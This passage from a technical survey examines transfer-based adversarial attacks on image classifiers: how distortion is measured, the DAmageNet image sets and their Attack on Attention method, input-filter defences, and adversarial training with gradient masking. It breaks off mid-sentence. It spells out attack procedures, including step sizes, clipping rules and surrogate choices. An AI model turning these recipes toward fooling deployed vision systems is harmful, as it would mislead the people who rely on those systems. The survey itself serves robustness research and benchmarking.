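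Chen and colleagues conclude that several well-known methods transfer better partly because they change the picture more. Under a cap of 16/255, they put the RMSE of ordinary PGD images at about 7 and that of momentum images at about 12, some 70% higher. FGSM, which spends its whole budget on every value, comes close to 16. (Momentum had produced *smaller* changes than plain gradient descent in the first experiment, probably because it reaches a given loss in fewer steps and that experiment stopped it there.)

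They attribute PGD's low figure to gradients that are large at a few pixels and small at most. Sign reversals also keep changes small, which is why I-FGSM left the red value in the earlier example only 1 away from its start. Besides overfitting, FGSM's larger changes may also help explain why it beat I-FGSM on the vision transformer.

The third experiment is weaker evidence than it appears, because an RMSE of 15 is close to the maximum possible under a cap of 16. If each colour value either changes by the full 16 or doesn't change at all, 88% of them have to change. The optimisers could then differ in hardly anything except the direction of each change. Matching them at an RMSE of 7, where ordinary PGD images lie, would have been a harder test.

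All seven methods also share the same loss, the same unmodified surrogates and no augmentation. Zhao and colleagues' measurements can be used to see whether total change explains the success of other kinds of attack. They report the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), which is the RMSE on a logarithmic scale:

$$\mathrm{PSNR} = 48.13 - 20 \log_{10}(\mathrm{RMSE})$$

| Attack | RMSE | SSIM | LPIPS | Success on DenseNet-121 | Success on vision transformer |
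|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 10.0 | 0.714 | 0.175 | 79.6% | 21.2% |
| Momentum | 14.6 | 0.576 | 0.290 | 85.7% | 31.4% |
| DI (random resizing) | 10.2 | 0.713 | 0.176 | 99.0% | 36.9% |
| FIA (feature loss) | 12.0 | 0.647 | 0.225 | 97.5% | 61.8% |
| BIA (trained generator) | 15.0 | 0.537 | 0.400 | 97.1% | 50.3% |
| CDA (trained generator) | 15.7 | 0.605 | 0.337 | 99.2% | 82.1% |

*Zhao and colleagues' results at 16/255, with RMSE converted from their average PSNR. The surrogate is a ResNet-50, or a ResNet-152 for the generators. Success means that the victim's label is wrong. SSIM is higher, and LPIPS lower, for pictures closer to the original.*

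DI transfers far better than PGD while changing the image almost exactly as much. It also transfers better than momentum, which changes the image much more. The gap in success rate between DI and PGD is even wider at 8/255, where DI succeeds on the DenseNet-121 91.6% of the time with an RMSE of 5.4, and PGD succeeds 53.9% of the time with an RMSE of 5.3. The total amount of change therefore can't explain the improvement from DI's random resizing. It may explain a good part of the improvement from momentum, which gained six points over PGD while RMSE rose from 10.0 to 14.6.

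Under the same cap, PGD's RMSE is about 10 here and about 7 in Chen and colleagues' account. The attack and the cap evidently don't determine the distortion, so a paper has to report it.

In *Transfer Attacks Revisited*, Mao, Fu and colleagues (2022) found a similar pattern in commercial image-recognition services from Google, Amazon, Alibaba and Baidu. They combined nine attacks with various surrogates and compared the services' misclassification rate with the size of the alterations to the images. The rate had a correlation above 0.8 with the Euclidean norm of the alterations, but at most 0.41 with their max norm.

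They then tested alterations that used no gradient but made the largest total change a cap allows. They randomly added or subtracted 0.1 from every colour value (about 25 on the 0 to 255 scale) and redrew the noise up to 1,000 times until it fooled the surrogate. Google's service misclassified 39.1% of these images, Baidu's 36.7%, Alibaba's 25.4% and Amazon's 16.5%. For the designed attacks on ResNet surrogates, the averages were 23.2%, 19.3%, 6.4% and 7.1%, in the same order. However, those averages include several attacks designed to find the smallest alteration that works, and noise of 25 on every value is larger than any budget in the table above. The result is good evidence that the size of the changes matters, but it doesn't show that their direction is unimportant.

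### Clipping and stopping

Attack code can enforce a limit in two ways. The first is clipping after each step, as in I-FGSM. This keeps every image within the limit however long the attack runs, but the resulting RMSE depends on the optimiser.

The second method is to measure the RMSE after each step and stop once it reaches a threshold. This makes the total change nearly equal across images, though usually a little too large. A step that moves each value by at most $\alpha$ can raise the RMSE by up to $\alpha$. Suppose the threshold is 7, the step is 2, and the RMSE is 6.2. The attack takes another step and may stop at 7.9. Since no image stops below the threshold, the average for a whole set lies above it. Smaller steps reduce the excess. The attacker can also multiply the final alteration by 7/7.9, which brings the RMSE back to 7 apart from rounding.

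A stopping rule alone does not limit how much a single colour value can change. A value that moves in the same direction for ten steps of 2 changes by 20, even if the RMSE of the image is only 7. Chen and colleagues prevented this in their third experiment by clipping changes at 16/255 as well as stopping at 15.

The choice of distortion measure matters for adversarially trained victims because most were trained on images perturbed within a max-norm limit. The RMSE cannot exceed the largest change, so an image with an RMSE of 7 on the 0–255 scale must contain at least one change of 7 or more. Such an image is always outside the training limit of a model trained at 4/255, but it may be within the limit of one trained at 8/255.

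### Curves instead of one threshold

A model or attack can look better at one budget than at others, so Dong, Fu and colleagues (2019) plotted accuracy against the budget in *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness*. For attacks with a distortion cap, they ran a binary search over $\epsilon$ for each image to find the smallest budget at which the attack succeeded. A model's accuracy at a given budget is the share of images for which the attack needs a larger budget to succeed. They tested 15 attacks on 16 models, with eight models for CIFAR-10 and eight for ImageNet.

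Some of the curves crossed. Under white-box attacks on CIFAR-10, a model trained with TRADES, a variant of adversarial training, did better than one trained with PGD at a budget of 0.05 (about 13/255) but worse at 0.15 (about 38/255).

In their transferred attacks on CIFAR-10, whether a PGD-trained model looks more robust than a standard one depends on the measure. Against DI images crafted on the TRADES model at 8/255, a standard ResNet-56 kept 73.3% accuracy and the PGD-trained model kept 70.0%, so a test at 8/255 alone would have suggested that adversarial training slightly reduced robustness. But the median budget needed to fool the PGD-trained model was larger, at 0.056 against 0.052. The standard model is more accurate on unaltered images, at 92.6% against 87.3%, but its accuracy falls faster as the budget grows.

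The ranking of attacks can also change with the distortion limit. In Zhao and colleagues' tests, CDA and DI do equally well against the DenseNet-121 at 16/255, but at 8/255 CDA succeeds on 45.4% of the images, half of DI's rate.

Dong and colleagues also plotted accuracy against the number of steps or queries, which distinguishes a model whose accuracy collapses after ten steps from one whose accuracy holds for a hundred. They strongly advise researchers to publish curves. This is laborious for a zero-query benchmark because its images are fixed files, so the builder has to craft and publish a separate set for each distortion budget. Scaling down the perturbations in the 16/255 images isn't enough, since an attack with a smaller budget may change the image in a different way.

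### The smallest change that works

A related approach drops the budget and measures how much distortion each image needs. Maho, Bonnet and colleagues (2021), in *ROBIC*, observed that accuracy tends to decay exponentially with RMSE, much like a radioactive sample, and they summarise the decay with a half-distortion:

$$\eta(D) = \eta(0)\, e^{-\lambda D}, \qquad D_{1/2} = \frac{\ln 2}{\lambda}$$

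Here $\eta(D)$ is the accuracy when the attacker may use an RMSE of up to $D$. The exponential fitted the measurements closely, with an average $R^2$ of 99%.

Under white-box attack, a standard ResNet-50 had a half-distortion of 0.10, equivalent to changing one colour value in a hundred by a single level. An adversarially trained ResNet-50 had 2.56. Under a query attack, the standard model had 2.77 and the adversarially trained one 9.88, so the advantage of adversarial training shrank from a factor of 26 to less than 4. Neither attack is a transfer attack, but the change in the ratio suggests that a robustness figure measured against one kind of attacker may not hold for another. Half-distortion also doesn't account for accuracy on unaltered images, which was 60.8% for the adversarially trained ResNet-50 and 77.9% for the standard one.

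*ROBIC* also addresses differences in input scale, which can spoil any of these comparisons. Some networks take inputs from 0 to 1, some from −1 to 1, and some from about −3 to 3. A distortion budget of 0.03 is nearly 8 pixel levels on the first scale and nearly 4 on the second. The benchmark therefore measures distortion on the image itself, where pixel values are whole numbers from 0 to 255.

Maho, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Furon (2023), in *How to choose your best allies for a transferable attack?*, applied the idea to transfer. Their complaint about success rates is that a very robust surrogate forces the attack to make large changes, and large changes will fool any weaker victim. The success rate is then high even if the surrogate pointed in a mediocre direction. So they kept only the direction $u$ of each alteration, and scaled it to the smallest size that fools the victim $f_t$:

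$$d = \min\{\delta : \arg\max_k f_{t,k}(x + \delta u) \neq y\}$$

Each transferred attack was scored by comparing its distortion with that of two reference attacks on the same victim. A score of 1 means that the transferred attack needs as little distortion as a white-box attack, and 0 means that it needs as much as a query attack that uses 2,000 queries per image. The average score across 48 models and 100 ImageNet images was below zero. With the best single surrogate for each victim, the average was positive but under 0.5.

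This makes transfer look much less effective than the success rates in the previous section did, which is fair if the attacker cares about distortion. However, finding $d$ requires a search that queries the victim repeatedly, which a zero-query attacker cannot do. An evaluator with access to the victim can run the search, but then the saved files no longer define the test.

### Measures of what people see

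Distortion limits are a proxy for how visible a change is to people, and neither the max norm nor the RMSE measures that well. The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares brightness, contrast and structure between two pictures, and equals 1 when they are identical. *Measuring the Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (Petrov and Hospedales, 2019) already reported SSIM alongside a max-norm cap. LPIPS compares the features that a neural network computes from the two pictures. Zhao and colleagues measured SSIM and LPIPS, as well as a colour-difference formula called ΔE and the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the features of whole sets of pictures.

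Under the same cap, almost all of their 23 transfer attacks scored worse than plain PGD on these measures. The trained generators were strong attacks, but their perturbations were among the most visible. DI's SSIM and LPIPS scores are nearly the same as PGD's, however, so an attack can transfer better without being more visible.

The measures can disagree sharply. RFA, which crafts its images on an adversarially trained surrogate, had an RMSE of about 15 and one of the worst colour differences, yet its SSIM of 0.751 was the best. Zhao and colleagues suggest that this is because its smooth changes preserve the image's structure. LPIPS and FID have another weakness, because both rely on the features of image classifiers, which adversarial examples are designed to disrupt. CDA's FID was 1,099, compared with 34 for PGD, and some of that gap may reflect how badly CDA disrupts networks in general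 rather than how bad its images look.

Zhao and colleagues asked ten graduate students who knew about adversarial examples to compare 3,000 pairs of altered images. Both images in a pair came from the same original, and the students said which had the higher quality or that the two were similar. They rated the generators' images lowest. Because both images were altered, the test ranks attacks but doesn't measure how often people would notice an alteration.

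*Latent Transfer Attack* (2026) reports a small test in which eight people saw one picture at a time and judged whether it was original or modified. They called 91.5% of the unaltered pictures original, but only 11.5% and 19.2% of those from two recent attacks that alter pixels directly. DiffAttack, which uses a diffusion model to make its changes, had the highest rate among the attacks, with 57.0% of its pictures called original.

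An older and larger test had a very different result. In *Adversarial Camouflage* (2020), 130 people recruited online made 1,953 judgements and called PGD images at 16/255 "natural and realistic" 77.3% of the time. That standard was easier to meet, since a grainy photograph can still look realistic. PGD also makes smaller total changes than most transfer attacks. For both reasons, the test is weak evidence that 16/255 is imperceptible.

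People can notice that a picture has been altered and still label it correctly. In these tests, nobody was asked what the pictures showed.

*SCOOTER* (2025) covers unrestricted attacks, which have no norm limit and may recolour or redraw parts of a picture. Among images made by the same attack, human ratings of how visible the alteration was had, for most attacks, no clear relation to how many models an image fooled. Zhao and colleagues' finding that visibility and transfer go together can also be right, because they compared one attack with another. Attacks that transfer well may be more visible on average, even if the most visible images from any one attack are no more likely to transfer.

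## DAmageNet, the first public set of zero-query adversarial images

In December 2019, Chen and colleagues released DAmageNet, a public set of 96,020 altered ImageNet photographs for testing classifiers. Until then, researchers testing a model against transferred attacks had to pick an attack, find surrogate models and craft the images themselves. In 2020, the team reused the name for a different set, which had 50,000 images, more distortion and a published method.

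### The 2019 set

The first set had about 100 images for each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. All were made from training photographs, and they differed from the originals by an average RMSE of about 3.8. Chen and colleagues wrote that they had not accessed the models they tested, and they left the description of their method for a later paper.

Five models in their results had an error rate of 100.0%, which, allowing for rounding, means that each labeled at most 48 of the 96,020 images correctly. Such a score is hard to believe for a model that the attacker did not use, especially when the distortion is so low. It suggests that the attacker used these five models to craft the images or to decide which ones to keep.

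A bachelor's thesis by the paper's first author, *Semantic-Based Adversarial Attack and Its Transferability* (Chen, 2020), supports the suspicion. It explains how to make a set of exactly 96,020 images, which is almost certainly the 2019 set, although the thesis gives its RMSE as 4.2. Chen attacked VGG19 in at most 20 small steps, stopping once a second network, Inception-v3, changed its answer. Chen then kept only the images to which Inception-v3 and VGG19 gave the same wrong label and which NASNet-Large, Inception-ResNet-v2, Xception and DenseNet-121 all mislabelled.

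Six networks took part. In the thesis, VGG19 and the four networks that only filtered images each have an error rate of 99.9%. Inception-v3 has an error rate of 96.7%, which is odd because the filter should have removed every image the network classified correctly. Perhaps the final test prepared the images differently.

The thesis describes this set as made "with query", while the 2019 paper called it "essentially zero-query". Either description is defensible, depending on which network is attacked. The test was zero-query for nine other standard networks in the thesis, which weren't used to make the set. Their error rates ranged from 81.8% for ResNet-152 to 99.7% for VGG16. Even these figures overstate how well the attack works without filtering, because an image that has already fooled six networks is more likely to fool a seventh. The thesis doesn't report how many images failed the filter.

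(Anyone who reads the thesis should know that it numbers the sets the other way round. There, the 96,020 images are "DAmageNet2".)

### A loss on the heat map

*Universal Adversarial Attack on Attention and the Resulting Dataset DAmageNet* (2020) introduced the second set and its method, Attack on Attention (AoA). The journal version appeared in *IEEE Transactions on Pattern Analysis and Machine Intelligence* in 2022, according to a publication list at Shanghai Jiao Tong University. This time the team used VGG19 as the surrogate, altered all 50,000 ImageNet validation images, and kept every result.

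"Attention" here means a heat map of the parts of a picture that contributed most to a network's score for some class, not the attention layers in a transformer. AoA computes the map with softmax gradient layer-wise relevance propagation, which works backwards from the network's output to the picture. At each layer, it divides the relevance among that layer's inputs according to the network's weights, until every pixel has a value. The softmax gradient version also contrasts the chosen class with the others at the start, so maps for different classes differ clearly.

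Chen attacks the map because networks of different designs produce similar maps. If the networks rely on the same parts of a picture, an alteration that spoils one network's map should spoil the others' too. The thesis illustrates the similarity with three pictures and three networks, which is thin evidence. The transfer results are a better test of the idea.

Write $h(x, y)$ for the heat map of image $x$ and correct class $y$, and $\|h\|_1$ for the sum of its absolute values. Let $y'$ be the class with the highest probability apart from $y$. Chen tried four losses, all of which the attack lowers:

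- shrink the map for the correct class;
- move that map to other parts of the picture;
- reduce the *difference* between $\|h(x, y)\|_1$ and $\|h(x, y')\|_1$;
- reduce the *ratio* between them, by means of a logarithm.

The last is the logarithmic boundary loss:

$$L_{\log}(x) = \log \|h(x, y)\|_1 - \log \|h(x, y')\|_1$$

Chen crafted images on a ResNet-50 with each loss and tested them on six other networks. Ordinary PGD, which raises the classification loss, caused an average error rate of 45.3%. The average was 49.6% for shrinking the map and 49.3% for moving it. The difference loss did worse than PGD, at 38.8%, but its logarithmic version reached 55.2%.

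The last two are far apart even though both compare the same two maps. Chen attributes this to heat map values varying a lot between networks. The logarithmic loss ignores overall scale, so it depends less on the surrogate. For example, suppose the totals for the correct class and its rival are 300 and 100 on one network, and 30 and 10 on another. The differences are 200 and 20, but the logarithmic loss is 1.10 on both.

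The final loss adds the ordinary classification loss $L$, with a minus sign because the attacker wants to raise it:

$$L_{\mathrm{AoA}}(x) = L_{\log}(x) - \lambda\, L(f(x), y), \qquad \lambda = 1000$$

This raised the average to 58.5%. The heat map still influences the attack despite the weight of 1,000 on the classification loss, because the two terms are on different scales. If the classification loss dominated, the attack would behave like PGD, but it does 13 points better.

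### Algorithm 1

AoA is a single loop, given as Algorithm 1 in the 2020 paper. In the paper's experiments, no colour value may change by more than 25.5, the step size is 2, and the attack stops once the RMSE exceeds 7.

1. Start with the unaltered picture, $x_0 = x$.
2. Measure the RMSE between the current picture $x_k$ and the original. If it is above 7, stop and output $x_k$.
3. Run $x_k$ through the surrogate, compute the heat maps for the correct class and its strongest rival, and combine them with the classification loss to get $L_{\mathrm{AoA}}(x_k)$.
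4. Compute $g$, the gradient of that loss with respect to the picture. This takes more work than in PGD, because the attacker has to differentiate the heat map calculation as well.
5. Divide $g$ by its average absolute value, take a step against it, and clip:

$$x_{k+1} = \mathrm{Clip}_{x,\epsilon}\left\{x_k - \alpha\, \frac{g}{\|g\|_1 / N}\right\}, \qquad \alpha = 2, \quad \epsilon = 25.5$$

6. Go back to step 2.

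AoA uses the size of each gradient as well as its sign, while FGSM and its relatives use only the sign. Suppose the average absolute gradient across an image is 0.1, and the average change per step is 2 before clipping. If one pixel has gradients of −0.03 for red, +0.0002 for green and −0.5 for blue, its red value rises by 0.6, its green value falls by 0.004 and its blue value rises by 10. If blue's gradient stayed the same, its total change would reach 30 on the third step, and clipping would limit it to 25.5.

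The attack continues after VGG19, the surrogate, misclassifies the image, and stops only when it has used up the permitted distortion. This probably pushes the image well past the point where VGG19 fails, which leaves more margin for fooling other networks. In Chen's experiments this took about ten steps. Four would have been enough if every pixel value had kept moving in the same direction, so many must have reversed direction.

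The released images have an average RMSE of 7.23, about what a stopping rule of 7 should produce. Individual values could change by up to 25.5 out of 255, compared with 16 in most transfer tests, so a few pixels may have changed much more than the average suggests. The RMSE is therefore not a budget of about 7/255, though it is easy to misread it as one.

### Scale averaging and the choice of surrogate

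To make the released set, Chen combined AoA with scale averaging (SI), which computes gradients on dimmer copies of the picture as well:

$$g = \frac{1}{m} \sum_{i=0}^{m-1} \nabla_x L_{\mathrm{AoA}}\big(x / 2^i\big)$$

A colour value of 200 becomes 100 in the second copy, 50 in the third, and so on. The object in the picture is the same at every brightness, so the attack has to find alterations that work on all the copies.

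Chen tested the two ingredients separately on 1,000 random validation images, excluding those the victim model already misclassified. Every attack used a ResNet-50 surrogate and stopped once its RMSE passed 7, so larger changes to the images cannot explain the differences in results. Chen and others later used the same control to compare optimisers.

| Attack | DenseNet-121 | Inception-ResNet-v2 | NASNet-Large | Average of seven victims |
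|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 67.8% | 35.6% | 28.4% | 44.1% |
| PGD with momentum and DI | 70.5% | 43.3% | 35.7% | 50.9% |
| PGD with scale averaging | 81.2% | 48.7% | 38.6% | 58.0% |
| AoA | 78.4% | 49.0% | 39.6% | 57.0% |
| AoA with momentum and DI | 74.1% | 50.4% | 44.2% | 56.6% |
| AoA with scale averaging | 90.5% | 64.6% | 57.9% | 71.8% |

*Error rates in Chen's tests, on images that each victim labels correctly when unaltered. The averages also cover Inception-v3, ResNet-152, VGG19 and Xception.*

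On Inception-ResNet-v2, the attention loss raises the error rate from 35.6% to 49.0%, and adding scale averaging raises it to 64.6%. But scale averaging on plain PGD reaches 48.7% without a heat map. Each method alone raises the error rate by about the same amount, and their combined gain is close to the sum of the two, so they probably fix different weaknesses. Momentum and DI help PGD but, on average, don't improve the attention loss.

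The table matches the attacks' distortion but not their computation. Scale averaging needs several gradients per step, and other methods of that kind lost their advantage once Li and colleagues matched the computation. Nobody has shown that the same would happen to AoA. The most reliable measure of AoA's advantage is its lead over PGD with scale averaging, which is about 14 points on average.

Changing the surrogate from ResNet-50 to VGG19 raised the error rate about as much as adding both the attention loss and scale averaging. On the six victim networks used with both surrogates, plain PGD images from ResNet-50 caused 42.5% errors. Plain PGD images from VGG19 caused 70.3%, and the full attack on ResNet-50, with both additions, caused 70.4%. AoA on VGG19, without scale averaging, caused 78.9%.

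Chen suggests that VGG19 works so well as a surrogate because its heat maps are clearer. That can't be a general rule, since VGG19 did worse than ResNet-50 in Li and colleagues' tests. Li's victim models included transformers and newer convolutional networks, whereas Chen's were all convolutional networks from the 2010s.

### Results on standard models

Chen tested the second set on 13 standard models from Keras, a software library that distributes trained networks:

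| Model | Error on unaltered images | Error on DAmageNet | Error on DAmageNet after JPEG |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19 (the surrogate) | 38.60% | 99.99% | 99.99% |
| VGG16 | 38.51% | 99.85% | 99.67% |
| DenseNet-121 | 26.85% | 96.14% | 93.96% |
| DenseNet-169 | 25.16% | 94.09% | 91.72% |
| ResNet-50 | 36.65% | 93.94% | 91.88% |
| DenseNet-201 | 24.36% | 93.44% | 90.52% |
| NASNet-Mobile | 27.03% | 92.81% | 90.42% |
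| Xception | 21.38% | 90.57% | 88.53% |
| Inception-v3 | 22.52% | 89.84% | 87.82% |
| ResNet-101 | 29.38% | 88.13% | 85.44% |
| Inception-ResNet-v2 | 24.60% | 88.09% | 85.01% |
| ResNet-152 | 28.65% | 86.78% | 83.93% |
| NASNet-Large | 17.77% | 86.32% | 83.31% |

*Top-1 error over all 50,000 images, including those that a model gets wrong when unaltered.*

VGG19's 99.99% is a white-box result, so it doesn't count as transfer. VGG16 is a valid test of transfer, but it is nearly the same network as VGG19, with three fewer layers. The other eleven range from 86.3% to 96.1%, still very high for images made on one surrogate. Adversarially trained models vary far more, from 35.4% to 82.2%.

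Some of these networks don't meet a strict definition of a held-out victim either. Chen had compared the losses by how well they transferred to DenseNet-121, ResNet-152, Inception-v3, Inception-ResNet-v2 and NASNet-Large, and all five appear in the table. Their error rates average 89.4%, lower than the 92.1% average for ResNet-101, NASNet-Mobile, DenseNet-169 and DenseNet-201, which had no role in the development. Tuning the attack to the five should have made their error rates higher than the other four's, so the averages give no sign of it. The comparison is rough, since the other four are close relatives of networks that Chen had used.

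NASNet-Large illustrates the effect of testing a model on images it helped to filter. It helped filter the first set but not the second, and its error rate fell from 99.9% on the first to 86.3% on the second, even though the second set is more distorted. ResNet-50 had no part in making either set, and its error rate rose slightly, from 92.5% to 93.9%.

### Input filters

One defence that takes little computation is to filter each picture before classifying it, to try to remove the alteration. Chen tried four such filters on the second set: JPEG compression; pixel deflection, which replaces some pixels with their neighbours and smooths the result; total variance minimisation, which rebuilds a smoother version of the picture; and a filter that adds random changes.

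The four filters hardly helped the standard models. None lowered any standard model's error rate by more than 4.6 points, and JPEG lowered it by 2.3 points on average across the 12 standard models other than VGG19.

In the earlier tests with a ResNet-50 surrogate, JPEG compression reduced DenseNet-121's error on the full attack from 90.5% to 81.0%, but on DAmageNet it reduced the error only from 96.1% to 94.0%. This may be partly because the VGG19 images are stronger, so enough of the alteration survives compression. Unlike the earlier tests, DAmageNet also counts pictures that a network gets wrong even without the attack, and removing the alteration from those will seldom correct the label.

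The thesis includes one stronger filter, random smoothing, in its ResNet-50 tests but not in its DAmageNet tests. This filter adds heavy noise to 100 copies of the picture and combines the classifier's predictions. It cut Inception-ResNet-v2's error from 64.6% to 34.6% but raised VGG19's from 80.4% to 89.9%. It takes about 100 times as long as an ordinary prediction, so Chen considers comparing it with the other filters unfair. Results on the released images would still have been useful.

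### ImageNet-A and ImageNet-C

Two other collections with similar names test something different. *Rethinking Natural Adversarial Examples for Classification Models* (2021) describes how the makers of ImageNet-A gathered real photographs from 200 ImageNet classes and ran them through a ResNet-50. They deleted the photographs it labelled correctly or got wrong at low confidence, then removed pictures showing several objects by hand, which left 7,500. These unaltered photographs are sometimes called "natural adversarial examples".

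ImageNet-C consists of validation images altered by 15 kinds of general damage, such as blur, bad weather and digital noise, each at five levels of severity. The alterations are the same for every classifier tested and are made without gradients. At the higher levels, anyone can see them.

A failure on either collection indicates that a model copes badly with unusual or damaged photographs. DAmageNet's pictures are close copies of ordinary ones, so Chen attributes failures on them to the network's "over-sensitivity" to small changes. A model can improve on one kind of test without improving as much on the other.

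A standard ResNet-50 scores 0.0% accuracy on ImageNet-A because the dataset includes only images that ResNet-50 misclassified. That score is therefore as uninformative as VGG19's on DAmageNet.

### Availability and later use

The thesis gives download links for both sets on Baidu, a Chinese file-sharing service. The GitHub repository of Chen and colleagues covers only the second set. Its front page lists scripts for testing models and regenerating the images, so anyone with the ImageNet validation set can rebuild a very close copy of DAmageNet even if the links stop working. Each file has the same name as its original, so the correct label is easy to look up.

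The images are already cropped and resized to 224 × 224 pixels. Enlarging them for a network that expects larger inputs may weaken the alterations slightly. The summary on the repository's front page is less reliable than the thesis. It lists an RMSE of 7.32, possibly a transposition of 7.23, and error rates of "up to" 85%, though the measured rates are all above 85%.

Mao and colleagues (2022), in *Enhance the Visual Representation via Discrete Adversarial Training*, used DAmageNet as a ready-made transfer test alongside white-box FGSM. They reported 5.94% accuracy for their ResNet-50, or 94.06% error, which is within about a tenth of a percentage point of Chen's result. The close match is reassuring because the two models clearly had different trained weights, with 24% error on unaltered images for Mao's and 37% for Chen's.

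Newer networks did much better. A vision transformer, ViT-B/16, had 71.0% error, and the same architecture with a stronger training recipe had 54.8%. The largest model tested, a ViT-Huge first trained to fill in missing parts of pictures, had 35.6%, about the same as the best adversarially trained model in Chen's tests, even though it had no adversarial training. The surrogate and all of Chen's victims were convolutional networks, so the alterations may work less well on transformers, and a fixed set of images can't be adjusted for them.

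Mao and colleagues' own method encodes each picture as a sequence of entries from a learned visual vocabulary, alters the picture so that some of those entries change, and trains on the decoded result. It lowered the ViT-Huge's error on DAmageNet from 35.6% to 29.6% and the ResNet-50's from 94.1% to 85.6%. It lowered the error of the ViT-B/16 with the stronger recipe by only half a point, although that model's accuracy under white-box FGSM rose from 44.3% to 51.8%.

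## How adversarially trained victims differ from one another

Chen's adversarially trained victims varied far more on DAmageNet than the standard models did, which is less surprising given how differently researchers had trained them. The training methods differ in the number of gradient steps and in where the altered images come from. Some methods generate the images with only the model being trained, while others use images generated with other networks.

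### Training on single-step images

Early adversarial training used small datasets such as MNIST. In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) extended it to ImageNet by training an Inception-v3 that is now usually called Inception-v3 adv. They replaced 16 of the 32 images in each batch with altered versions, made with a single gradient step using the network's current weights.

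Their step is a variant of FGSM. Where FGSM moves the picture away from its true label, theirs moves it towards $y_{LL}$, the class that the network considers least likely:

$$x' = x - \epsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(f(x), y_{LL})\big)$$

"Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale" avoids using the true label to generate training images because of a problem it calls label leaking. A network trained on ordinary FGSM images, which are made using the true label, became *more* accurate on FGSM images than on unaltered ones. The single-step alteration depends on the label in such a simple way that the network could apparently learn to infer the label from it.

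The training procedure also drew a new perturbation budget between 0 and 16 for each altered picture, because a network trained at one fixed budget resisted only that budget. Each altered picture had 0.3 times the weight of an unaltered one, so the altered half of a batch carried about 23% of the total weight.

At a perturbation size of 16/255, the adversarially trained network labelled 73.9% of single-step images correctly, compared with 29.5% for a standard Inception-v3. Its accuracy on unaltered images fell by less than one percentage point. But the training gave almost no protection against a white-box attacker who took several small steps. When Kurakin and colleagues repeated the same step many times, the trained network's accuracy was 1.5% at 16/255 and 7.5% at 4/255, compared with 0.7% and 5.5% for the standard network.

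This didn't seem to matter much for transfer. Images made with multi-step attacks transferred poorly at the time, and the network resisted those made with single-step attacks, so Kurakin and colleagues expected it to withstand attackers who couldn't see its parameters.

### Gradient masking

Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017), in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, showed that this was too optimistic. Single-step training lowers the loss on $x_{\mathrm{step}}$, the image that one gradient step produces. A network can reach a low loss there in two very different ways:

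$$L(f(x_{\mathrm{step}}), y) \approx \max_{\|x'-x\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(f(x'), y) \approx 0 \qquad \text{or} \qquad L(f(x_{\mathrm{step}}), y) \ll \max_{\|x'-x\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(f(x'), y)$$

On the left, no permitted change to the image does much harm, which is what the defender wants. On the right is gradient masking, where harmful changes still exist but a single step no longer finds them because the gradient at the original image doesn't point toward them.

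Suppose an image had only one colour value, and an attack could change it by at most 4 levels. The loss is 0.2 at the original value, 0.3 at four levels below it, and 5 at four levels above it. Training has left a small kink at the original value, where the loss rises slightly as the value decreases. A single-step attack follows that slope, moves down 4 levels and reaches a loss of only 0.3. If an attacker happens to move up 2 levels first, they get past the kink. The loss there rises as the value increases, so they move up another 2 levels and reach a loss of 5.

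Tramèr and colleagues designed an attack that uses half the perturbation budget on a random step and the other half on one gradient step. At a budget of 16, adding the random step raised the error rate of Inception-v3 adv from 26.6% to 64.8%, but that of a standard Inception-v3 only from 69.6% to 80.0%. Two gradient steps without a random start produced a 58.3% error rate on Inception-v3 adv, so a random first step worked better than one that followed the network's own gradient.

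They also checked whether the loss surface had become flat around each picture, which would have been a real improvement. They found instead that the average gradient was larger than in the standard network (0.17 against 0.10) but agreed less with the direction a multi-step attack eventually took. The cosine similarity between the single-step and multi-step alterations (1 for identical directions, 0 for unrelated ones) fell from 0.13 to 0.02.

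Transferred images avoid this problem because their gradients come from a network without the kink in its loss surface. Single-step images crafted on an Inception-v4 fooled Inception-v3 adv 36.3% of the time, compared with 26.6% for images crafted on Inception-v3 adv itself. An attacker who knows less shouldn't do better, so a transferred attack that beats the white-box version of the same attack is a warning sign. Goodfellow and colleagues' MNIST network showed a slight version of this effect in 2014.

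### Borrowing images from other models

Tramèr and colleagues attribute the masking to the network's influence over its own training images. If training distorts the gradient, the single-step images become weaker, and the loss falls without any gain in robustness. Their remedy, ensemble adversarial training, takes some of the images from other pre-trained networks that stay fixed. For each batch, the procedure randomly selects either the network in training or one of the fixed networks to supply the gradient. The attack is still a single step towards the least likely class.

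The adversarial training images for Inception-v3 ens3 come from a standard Inception-v3, a ResNet-50 and the network being trained. Inception-v3 ens4 adds a fourth source, Inception-ResNet-v2, which is a larger relative of Inception-v3. The number in each name counts these sources. Each victim is a single network, although the name suggests several.

| Model | Unaltered images | White-box single step | Worst transferred attack |
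|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3, standard | 22.0% | 69.6% | 51.2% |
| Inception-v3 adv | 22.0% | 26.6% | 40.8% |
| Inception-v3 ens3 | 23.6% | 30.0% | 34.0% |
| Inception-v3 ens4 | 24.2% | 43.3% | 33.4% |
| Inception-ResNet-v2, standard | 19.6% | 50.7% | 44.4% |
| Inception-ResNet-v2 adv | 19.8% | 21.4% | 34.5% |
| Inception-ResNet-v2 ens | 20.2% | 26.0% | 27.0% |

*Top-1 error rates in Tramèr and colleagues' tests, with a budget of 16. The transferred attacks come from three networks that lent no training images.*

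Training on adversarial images generated on other models improved robustness to transferred attacks and reduced gradient masking. It did not improve white-box robustness to multi-step attacks, where error rates were similar to those of Inception-v3 adv.

The protection against transfer is also conditional. Tramèr and colleagues prove a bound on the error under a future transferred attack, provided that the attack is not "much stronger", on average, than those used in training. That assumption looked reasonable in 2017, because plain FGSM was the strongest transferred attack they tried. It is much harder to rely on now that researchers have added random resizing, variance tuning and other methods to multi-step attacks.

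### Training on multi-step images

The other way to avoid masking is to train the network against a strong attack. Mądry and colleagues used PGD, and tested how well it maximises the loss by running it from 100,000 random starting points around each of several MNIST and CIFAR-10 images. The runs ended at different altered images but at very similar losses. From this, Mądry and colleagues conjecture that an attacker who uses only gradients is unlikely to find an image with a much higher loss than PGD finds. This evidence falls short of a guarantee, but there was no comparable evidence for the single-step models.

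A result called Danskin's theorem explains why the quality of the inner attack matters so much. If $\delta^*$ is the worst permitted alteration, then

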